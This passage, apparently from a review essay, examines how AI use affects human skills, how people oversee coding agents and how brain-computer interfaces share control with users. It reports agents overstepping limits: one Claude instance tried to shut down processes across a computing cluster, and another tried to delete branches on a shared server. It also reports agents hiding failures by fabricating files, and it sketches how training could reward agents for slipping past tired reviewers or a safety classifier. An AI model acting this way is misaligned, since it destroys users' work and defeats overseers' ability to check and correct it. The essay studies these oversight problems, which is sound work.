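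A more famous study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), used electrodes on the scalp to measure the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated, was weakest in the ChatGPT group. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The former ChatGPT users still showed weaker connectivity than people who had been writing unaided.

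Mitchell and colleagues cite this as initial evidence that AI's negative effects on thinking may be measurable. In a published comment, Stanković and colleagues criticise the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and the inconsistent reporting of the results. The comparison in the fourth session is also unequal, because the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the others had already done so three times. Weaker connectivity also isn't the same as a loss of skill. People who let ChatGPT write for them would be expected to think less about the essay, and the recordings don't measure whether they could still spot a bad argument.

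### What people hand over to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for signs that people were giving up their own judgement. They used Claude models to rate how likely each conversation was to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion. It had severe potential to distort values if the user systematically left moral judgements to Claude, and actions if the user let Claude make decisions across much of their life.

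| What was at risk | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The most common severe kind was potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate cases were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some of the clearest cases, users sent messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, often saying "it wasn't me".

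In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. A person whose beliefs an AI has distorted doesn't know it, so a company can't rely on her ratings to find out whether its AI misleads people.

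The percentages are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. They also saw only single conversations, so they would have missed a user who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it. They didn't measure whether people could still do what they handed over to AI. Someone who asks Claude to write an apology to her sister may be able to write one herself.

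### Amplification and replacement

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a way to tell whether an AI amplifies a person's thinking or replaces it. Their two main measures are

- amplification index = synergy / the better partner's performance alone
- drift rate = (the person's unaided performance at a later test − her unaided performance at an earlier test) / time between the tests

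Synergy is how much better the team performs than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Drift is the change over time in how well the person performs without the AI, so measuring it requires periodically testing the person alone. An AI amplifies thinking if synergy is positive and the drift rate is zero or higher.

Suppose an analyst working alone finds 70% of the errors in a set of reports and an AI working alone finds 80%. Together they find 88%, so the index is +10%. A year later they still find 88% together, but she finds only 58% alone, a drift of −1 point a month. Her employer would see no change in the team's results, although she has become much less able to notice when the AI fails.

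The drift rate works less well for beginners. A trainee who goes from 20% to 50% in a year has positive drift, even if she would have reached 67% without AI. To detect that loss, researchers need a comparison group that learned without AI. Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only in a computer simulation, where preventing all loss of skill did not make the team better than the AI alone. The team did better only after they changed the model so that the person's ability contributed to the joint result. Similarly, an analyst's skills would not improve the result if she never got to question the AI's reports.

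A test of oversight without AI should measure how well people find errors, since a person might still do a task well but be bad at checking someone else's work. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a design that comes close to this. Novices built a program, some of them with AI. The experimenters then switched off the AI, put a fault into each participant's own code and gave them 30 minutes to find and repair it. Repeating such a test over several days would help separate the possible causes of a low score, because someone who had only stopped making an effort should recover quickly, while someone who had never learned to debug would not.

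### Calculators, search engines and skills not worth keeping

People have given up skills to machines before without obvious harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and they don't count this as a loss of power over that person's life. They are right about someone who only wants to get somewhere, but a ship's crew needs another way to find its position if the GPS starts giving a false one. Errors are also easier to avoid or catch with calculators and search engines than with a language model. A calculator rarely gets a sum wrong unless the user presses the wrong key, and a search engine shows pages that the user can compare, whereas a language model can give a plausible falsehood with nothing to compare it with. People may adapt to that too, but none of these studies lasted long enough to show whether they will.

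Another objection is that before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes. This is a serious problem for the Polish study, but not for Shen and Tamkin's experiment or Liu and colleagues' second experiment, both of which randomly assigned people to use AI. Those experiments were short, however. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure what people can do without AI, but not at the scale at which people now use it, while usage data cover that scale but don't show what people can do alone. It concludes that nobody has yet shown that AI is eroding learning at scale.

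Some skills aren't worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz, partly because remembering the exact form of a command matters less when an AI can supply it. Programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they now learn fewer programming languages, or learn them more superficially, and break problems into parts themselves less often. The survey does not show whether breaking down problems is an important skill for directing an AI.

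A user needs to say what she wants and recognise whether the result is useful. A checker also needs to know what a correct result would look like and work out why a wrong one is wrong. The X-ray experiment suggested that she should also know how accurate her own judgments are.

A checker may need practice at tasks she no longer has to do. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers who worked without AI became better at debugging because they made more errors while writing code and had to fix them. If people can learn debugging just as well by practising on faulty code written by an AI, programmers can safely stop writing code by hand. If they can't, beginners hired only to review an AI's code will need a skill that the job gives them little chance to learn.

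## What happens to oversight when people delegate work to agents?

An agent given a task plans a step, carries it out with a tool, reads the result and plans the next step. Suppose a programmer asks one to find out why some customers receive the same invoice twice. The agent searches the files for the billing code, runs the program until the fault appears, changes three lines and runs the tests. Two tests fail, so it tries a different change. It stops when the tests pass, when it needs information from her, or when she interrupts it.

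People who delegate work to an agent can step in at several points. Before the run, they can restrict what the agent may touch and agree on a plan with it. During the run, they can watch its progress and interrupt it, and the agent may pause at a permission prompt for them to approve a particular command. Afterwards they can review the result, but that is too late for some errors. If the agent deletes billing records while looking for a fault, even a careful review can only reveal the loss. For this reason, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a confirmation step before actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope.

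### Too much to read

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session the user wrote about four prompts, and each one set off an average of ten actions and 2,400 words of output. At 240 words a minute, a user would need ten minutes to read the output from one prompt. The median turn, the stretch of work between a prompt and the agent's next stop, lasts only about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The comparison is rough because it sets an average against a median, but a user who read everything would spend most of her time reading.

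By January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes in the autumn. People also run several agents at once. Suppose each agent takes an action every five seconds and a user needs ten seconds to judge each action. Reviewing full-time, she can check half the actions of one agent, 5% of the actions of ten agents, or 0.5% of the actions of a hundred. Vorwerck (2026) says in *Running auto mode in production*, a company article about Claude Code, that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

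The user therefore has to choose what to look at. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight at this scale as a problem of dividing scarce attention. She could check only the irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that these make up 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API, the interface other companies use to build on Claude. A person could review that small a share, provided that something reliably picks those actions out. But she would still miss faulty edits that she could have reversed if she had known about them.

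### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic compared new users of Claude Code with people who had used it for hundreds of sessions:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which they approve every action automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which they interrupt the agent | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, and they may also be better at recognizing when that happens. On this reading, they have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" and supervise at least as well as before.

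The less flattering reading is that experienced users have mostly stopped checking, and that interruptions have increased for other reasons. Only about a third of interruptions gave the agent missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Users who have turned off the prompts can no longer object by rejecting one, so some of their interruptions may simply replace those rejections.

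Longer turns could account for the rest of the increase. In the study of 400,000 sessions, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. If new and experienced users differed in the same way, new users would interrupt once in every 100 actions and experienced users once in about 133. This calculation treats skill at a task as if it were time spent with the product, so experienced users may not actually interrupt less per action. Still, it shows that a higher rate per turn is weak evidence of closer supervision.

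The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. The company adds that the product asks for approval by default, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

People were less involved in difficult work. On the public API, they had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. These questions help when the agent shows uncertainty, but not when it is confidently wrong.

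To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to follow the same users over time, plant errors in the agent's work, and record what share of those errors users catch and how often they stop the agent needlessly. It would also help to know whether users interrupt before or after the damage is done, and whether they notice when a usually reliable agent suddenly gets worse.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 400 programmers as they repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that someone else must accept) from AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, while their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. A reviewer's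 experience also predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence that steadily improving agents were not the main cause.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because people who trusted the code for good reasons would still have inspected it as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because even a careful reviewer writes fewer comments when she finds fewer faults. The study shows that reviewers objected less, but it didn't measure the code's quality, so we don't know whether they missed more faults.

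### Approval fatigue

Until recently, Claude Code required approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns of approval fatigue. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped the prompts altogether.

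A high approval rate can be consistent with careful reading, since even a perfect overseer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The same users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Many of those rejections were probably about preferences rather than errors, but they suggest that people still think about an agent's proposals when it seems worth their time.

An experiment reported in the same announcement gives much better evidence about the prompts. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. The published totals imply these results:

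| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's. Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

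Anthropic benefits commercially if people accept fewer prompts, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. Part of the decline during sessions may reflect differences between testers, since people who clicked through quickly could have reached 50 prompts sooner. But even if real users rejected three times as large a share of dangerous commands as these testers did, they would still approve most of the ones they saw.

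### When a classifier gives permission

Anthropic responded by letting the classifier decide. It made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps.

In this mode, the agent can read files and edit them within the project without asking permission. A classifier checks most other actions in two stages. The first is a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, and the second reasons more slowly about whatever the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code, and the agent tried to delete them from a shared server. The classifier would block this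 because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to.

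Anthropic later compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier projects.

When a classifier blocks an agent's action, no person has noticed anything, so the block is not human oversight. It may still be a better safeguard than a tired person. People then supervise the process instead of checking each action. The user can set rules for the classifier, approve plans and review results, while Anthropic's staff study the classifier's mistakes and revise it. Whether people can still oversee the agent depends on how well they do those jobs, which the classifier's success rate does not measure.

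A classifier could also make the user's own checking easier. Suppose that ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the error rates in the early tests, the classifier would flag about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. Roughly one in six of those 48 would be dangerous, so a user reviewing them would have a good reason to read each one. In auto mode, though, Claude usually finds another route without asking her. That saves her time, but she learns less about how the agent goes wrong. When Claude Code does ask her after repeated blocks, she may have to make a difficult decision about work she hasn't been following, which is the position Bainbridge warned about.

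Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who was already checking every action carefully. The experiment suggests that few people check permission prompts that carefully.

### Shortcuts developers take

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put in most of their effort before and after a run. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and others divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, whereas Anthropic describes active monitoring. But they mostly gave their agents small, quick tasks,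 so there was little to watch.

When developers reviewed the results, they relied on shortcuts. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. But agents can depart from their plans, and one developer had seen agents make an important technical decision, lose track of it and make a different one hours later. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests are good evidence only for the cases someone thought to include, and the agent may have written the tests. Developers also skimmed the agent's explanations, although one estimated that its reasons for what it had done were wrong about 10% of the time.

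Developers sometimes trusted agents most on work they knew least about. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This developer had the authority to reject the code but little basis for recognising a subtle error. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing agents can help, but different models may make the same mistake.

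One participant did read and approve every line, because colleagues might need to know exactly how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since no one could check everything an agent does. This is a fair defence of relying on good tests, but a weaker defence of trusting an agent to work in a language the developer doesn't know, because the developer can't tell when that trust is misplaced.

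Later studies found similar habits. Several people interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention. One said that following it too closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI". *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of the code, but 11 preferred the agent to check in only at important milestones.

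Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also concentrated on planning. Some had several agents work on a plan and used the agents' disagreements to find gaps in it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people use agents on live websites under four oversight designs, which differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based designs, but people were not correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they were visible.

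Chen and colleagues found that intervention depended partly on whether people could recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were shown the dangerous command and could reject it, but it appeared in the same kind of prompt as dozens of harmless commands.

### What the person still contributes

In the study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change.

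Users who understood the task better got better results. Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a program had to enforce could count as an expert without being able to program. It counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved her goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. After adjustment for the kind and value of the work, the results were as follows:

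| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that ended in verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Troubled sessions that still ended in verified success | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions that failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so people may not need mastery to direct an agent well. A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

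Part of the link between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measured expertise. The model rated users on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A user who happened to spot an error would therefore look more expert, and her session would also be more likely to succeed. The study identified trouble from visible signs such as error messages, failed tests and frustrated users, so it is good evidence that knowledgeable people help an agent recover from a known problem. It didn't measure whether they notice problems that produce no error message, which oversight also requires.

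### Does overseeing an agent weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users first develop approval fatigue and understand less of what the agent is doing, and eventually they lose some of the skill they would need to correct it. Their approvals may then make the next agent harder to oversee, because developers train models on human feedback and often judge agents by how users respond.

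The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later ones:

| Step in the argument | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents produce more than their users can read | Measured |
| Users approve dangerous requests | Measured, in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers |
| They miss more of them as a session goes on | Measured in the same experiment, though differences between testers may explain part of it |
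| Months of overseeing agents weaken their skills | Conjecture, based mostly on other uses of AI |
| Tired approvals enter training and reward agents that are harder to check | Conjecture |

The third step, fatigue, is easily confused with the fourth, loss of skill. A tester who misses a command after 50 prompts may be fully alert again the next morning, but rest won't help a programmer who can no longer debug. Most research on lost skill covers people who used AI to do a task, rather than people who oversaw agents, and even those results are mixed. There is good evidence that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the sense that people tire of approving requests, but not yet in the sense that they lose the ability to judge them.

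The feedback loop can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent can present a plan that lists the risks or one that leaves them out. Alert users approve 90% of the plans that list risks and 70% of those that don't, because they notice what is missing. Tired users approve 80% of the plans that list risks, which take more effort to consider, and 97% of the smooth ones. If t is the share of reviews by tired users, leaving out the risks wins more approvals when

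0.70(1 − t) + 0.97t > 0.90(1 − t) + 0.80t

which is true when t is greater than about 0.54. Below that level, training on approvals would favour the honest plan. Above it, training would favour the plan that is easier to wave through, which might in turn make users less careful.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that approvals from tired people have changed a real agent in this way. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", but there is evidence for parts of it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgement, so approval can diverge from what is good for the user. Mitchell and colleagues also cite tests in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. They fear that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its problematic behaviour to those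 areas.

Automatic screening would change this loop but might not end it. Developers would have fewer approvals from tired users to train on. But if they rewarded agents for getting actions past a classifier, the agents could learn to exploit its errors.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that an agent, unlike a search engine, takes a long series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. This difference is important, but their other evidence is weaker, since it includes people's own reports of losing focus and the disputed study of brain activity during essay writing. Users who reject 39% of plans may already have adapted somewhat by saving their attention for more important decisions. The testers' results show no sign of similar adaptation at permission prompts.

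Others think that better explanations and records of what agents do will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but argue that a tired user won't read them closely and that a better interface can't fully make up for hours of continuous approving. The developers who skip their agents' reasoning are evidence for this. The argument is less convincing against tools that do the checking themselves. Mitchell and colleagues accept automatic checks as a supplement to human review, along with breaks and planted errors, but in Anthropic's experiment the automatic system did nearly all the checking.

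Mitchell and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances needed for AI systems to reliably do what people want. The most ambitious objection to oversight is that such advances will make it unnecessary. Current agents are not yet that reliable. Inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster until the classifier stopped it. The shutdown would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that laws still require oversight, though that doesn't show it will always be needed.

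Their best reply is that training on human approval can't replace oversight if the people giving approval are careless. This reply is weaker when developers train agents on other signals, such as whether code passes its tests or whether another AI system approves. Approvals from tired overseers would then do less damage, but, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, human feedback would also do less to correct the agents.

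## Do brain–computer interfaces keep the user in charge?

Someone who moves a robotic arm through an AI-assisted brain–computer interface (BCI) shares control of each movement with the AI, unlike a programmer who gives an agent a request and leaves it to write the code. If the arm reaches for the wrong cup, the device may have decoded the user's brain activity incorrectly, or the AI may have inferred the wrong goal. The user may not know which, but she can still oversee the arm if she notices the mistake in time and can stop the arm.

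Few people use BCIs outside research so far. In November 2026, Neuralink announced that US regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that companies rely on when they apply to sell a device. The trial is for patients with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). More than 30 people had already taken part in Neuralink's research (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*), but the company did not announce how many would join the new trial or how long it would last. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used a speech implant every day for two years without researchers present, and who works full time.

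### From electrodes to action

Electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull pick up electrical activity, and software filters out noise such as signals from muscles. A decoder, a program trained on recordings of the user's brain activity, then estimates what she is trying to do. Older devices send that estimate straight to a cursor or an arm. Many newer ones first pass it through an AI layer that smooths a shaky path, guesses the target or completes a sentence. The user watches the result and adjusts.

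Developers add the AI layer because brain signals are hard to read, especially through the skull. Between 15% and 30% of users never achieve reliable control, even after extensive training, according to *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

*An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that leaves most of the work to the AI. A user who wants a drink looks at a mug through a headset for three seconds, and the headset then displays the words "Place" and "Use". To choose "Use", she imagines pulling with her right hand. The decoder has to reach the same answer three times in a row before the headset shows the command, and five seconds later a robot arm starts to carry it out. An AI model trained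 on demonstrations decides how the arm moves. Eighteen healthy volunteers used the device to drink, put away a spoon and operate an oven, and they almost always succeeded.

The user can cancel a selection by looking away before the device has finalized an action. If she looks away during the five seconds afterwards, the robot carries out the other command instead. This corrects the error if the decoder has confused "Place" with "Use", but it doesn't help if she wants neither.

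These devices only record brain activity. Others also stimulate the brain, and some of these adjust the stimulation automatically in response to what they record. Besides misrepresenting what its user wants, as a recording device can, a device that stimulates the brain might also change what she wants.

### Sharing control of a movement

Engineers often combine the user's signal with the machine's by taking a weighted average. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the usual formula:

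final command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × machine's command

The weight α runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the machine does. It can be fixed or change from moment to moment, typically rising as the machine's estimate of the user's goal becomes more certain.

Suppose that targets lie in a row, 10 cm apart, and that the cursor hits a target if it lands within 2 cm of the centre. The user always knows which target she wants, but the decoder misreads her aim with a standard deviation of 4 cm. The machine picks the right target 90% of the time and the one next to it 10% of the time, and always aims at the exact centre. Averaging the two positions gives these results:

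| User's share (1 − α) | Hits when the machine picks the right target | Hits when it picks the wrong one | Hits overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 75% | 50% | 37% | 48% |
| 50% | 68% | 7% | 62% |
| 25% | 95% | 0% | 86% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

As the user's share falls from 100% to 25%, the cursor reaches the target she wants more than twice as often, but her chance of reaching it when the machine guesses wrong falls from 38% to zero. She would probably prefer the device in the fourth row to the one in the first, and she'd be right to, even though she can no longer correct its wrong guesses.

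A real cursor takes several seconds to reach a target, so a user who sees it heading for the wrong one can steer the other way, and the machine can revise its guess. Whether this works depends on how the machine processes her correction. Saussus, Song and colleagues write in *Stabilization-Responsiveness Trade-offs in Continuous Shared-Control for Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* that most BCI control systems do not explicitly distinguish a random fluctuation in the signal from a real change of intent. A machine that smooths out random fluctuations may therefore smooth out real changes of intent too. If α, the machine's share of control, rises with its confidence, the user has the least influence when the machine is most confident, even if its guess is wrong.

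A user who controls only a small share of the movement can still be in charge of the outcome. *Rethinking Brain–Computer Interfaces for Soft Robotic Systems* makes this point about robots that do the physical work while the user picks targets, approves actions and makes occasional corrections. Similarly, a taxi passenger does none of the steering but decides where the car goes, as long as the driver has heard the address correctly and will stop when she asks.

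### The copilot experiment

The best-known test of this kind of help comes from the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested three healthy people and one with paralysed legs, using electrode caps. In one task, participants moved a cursor to one of eight targets and held it there for half a second. With an AI copilot, the healthy participants hit targets 2.1 times as often as they did without it, and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as often, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field.

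They also used a robotic arm to move a block to a target, with these results:

| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy, first | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy, second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy, third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The copilot used a camera to find the blocks and targets. The user steered the arm, and once it came within about 2.5 cm of a block or target, the copilot picked the block up or put it down. With four blocks and four targets on the table, a machine choosing at random would have found the right pair about 6% of the time. The paralysed participant succeeded in 31% of attempts, so the brain signal must have supplied a good deal of the direction.

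In a longer task with four blocks, the paralysed participant reached 93% success with the copilot and could not finish without it. An early version of the copilot once picked up the wrong block. Participants could correct mistakes in this task, for example by moving a block from the wrong target to the right one. This was real oversight, and it was possible because the mistakes were easy to see and undo. A user would have less opportunity to correct the same arm if it were pouring hot coffee.

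Results from one paralysed participant can't show how well the copilot would work for others. Lee and colleagues tested two more people with paralysed legs for a day each, but these participants' brain signals were not clear enough during the leg movements the device relied on.

### How much autonomy users want

In a larger study, *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas and colleagues (2026) compared three amounts of help. Thirty healthy people worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, each controlling a robot, and had ten minutes to get the right food and drink to the table. With assisted teleoperation, they steered the robot around the room with their eyes and chose each object and action. With shared autonomy, they picked a place and the robot drove there by itself. With full automation, they chose only a meal or a drink.

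| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Pairs that ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Average time for the task | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average time users spent giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

Users found full automation the easiest and generally preferred it. But nobody ran out of time in that condition, so the five pairs that failed must have received the wrong item. The weak point was the decoder, which in tests identified which of two movements a person was imagining only 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Under full automation, one misread choice could make the robot fetch the wrong dinner. Participants asked for more feedback and a way to intervene.

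Douglas and colleagues conclude that shared autonomy was more reliable and preserved users' sense of agency, the feeling that one's actions are one's own. Their data support this only weakly. The difference between 12 and 10 successes could easily be due to chance. The amount of automation had a barely significant effect on how much users felt in control (p = 0.046), and no two conditions differed significantly. The amount of automation had no detectable effect on how helpless users felt.

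Other studies differ on whether help makes people feel less in control. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, people who wore a motorised frame on their hips had an average agency score of 0.8 when it gave no help and 0.49 when it did. But *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* describes experiments in which people felt more in control when a machine improved their performance, even if they knew it was helping. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey about household robots, people expected a fully autonomous robot to give them no more sense of agency than one operated by a third party.

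If good results can make people feel in control, that feeling is poor evidence that they could stop a mistake. Researchers could test this ability directly by programming the machine to pursue the wrong goal on a few attempts, then counting how often the user notices and how often she redirects it. Repeating the test at several values of α would show where a given user loses the ability to correct a given device.

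### Finishing a patient's sentence

In a speech BCI, the decoder estimates which sounds or words the user is trying to say, and a language model works out which sentence is most likely. Following Bayes' rule, the system multiplies the odds of one word over another from the brain signal by the odds from the language model.

Suppose a patient talking to a nurse about leaving hospital tries to say "I am not ready" through a brain–computer interface. The brain signal favours "not" over "now" by 3 to 1, but the language model, given the conversation, favours "now" by 6 to 1. Combined, the odds are 2 to 1 for "now", so the device produces "I am now ready." If the signal had favoured "not" by 60 to 1, the combined odds would have been 10 to 1 for "not", and the device would have got it right. The language model therefore has the most influence when the brain signal is weakest, which is also when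 Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, thinks a fluent completion is most likely to misrepresent its user.

The UC Davis patient's 99% accuracy leaves room for errors of this kind. If it means 99% of words are correct and errors are independent, about one ten-word sentence in ten will contain a mistake. Without a language model there would be many more mistakes, but some would be obvious nonsense, so a listener would know to ask again.

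Chen and colleagues consider the objection that language models turn BCI users into supervisors who must watch constantly for plausible errors and correct them through a slow and noisy link. They reply that a device can display a confidence level, prompt the user when it is low, and learn from corrections. The user also has an advantage over an analyst who reads an AI's summary of documents she hasn't seen, because he knows what he was trying to say and can compare the output with that.

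That advantage shrinks if the user starts with only a vague intention. In July 2026 Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI to join Conduit, a start-up that wants to turn thoughts into text without surgery. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026) she imagines a working morning in 2027 when she looks at a graph and feels confused by its labels. A model turns the feeling into a written instruction to relabel the graph and automatically sends it to an AI agent, which starts work. Later, while she makes coffee, a passing thought about a lunch guest sets off another task. She presents this as optimistic but highly plausible, though current technology is nowhere near it. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) point out that decoders can't read arbitrary thoughts and need considerable cooperation and training from the user. But if such a device did work, the user would often have no sentence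 in mind to compare with the instruction. The user might read it, find it sensible and assume it matched the original thought.

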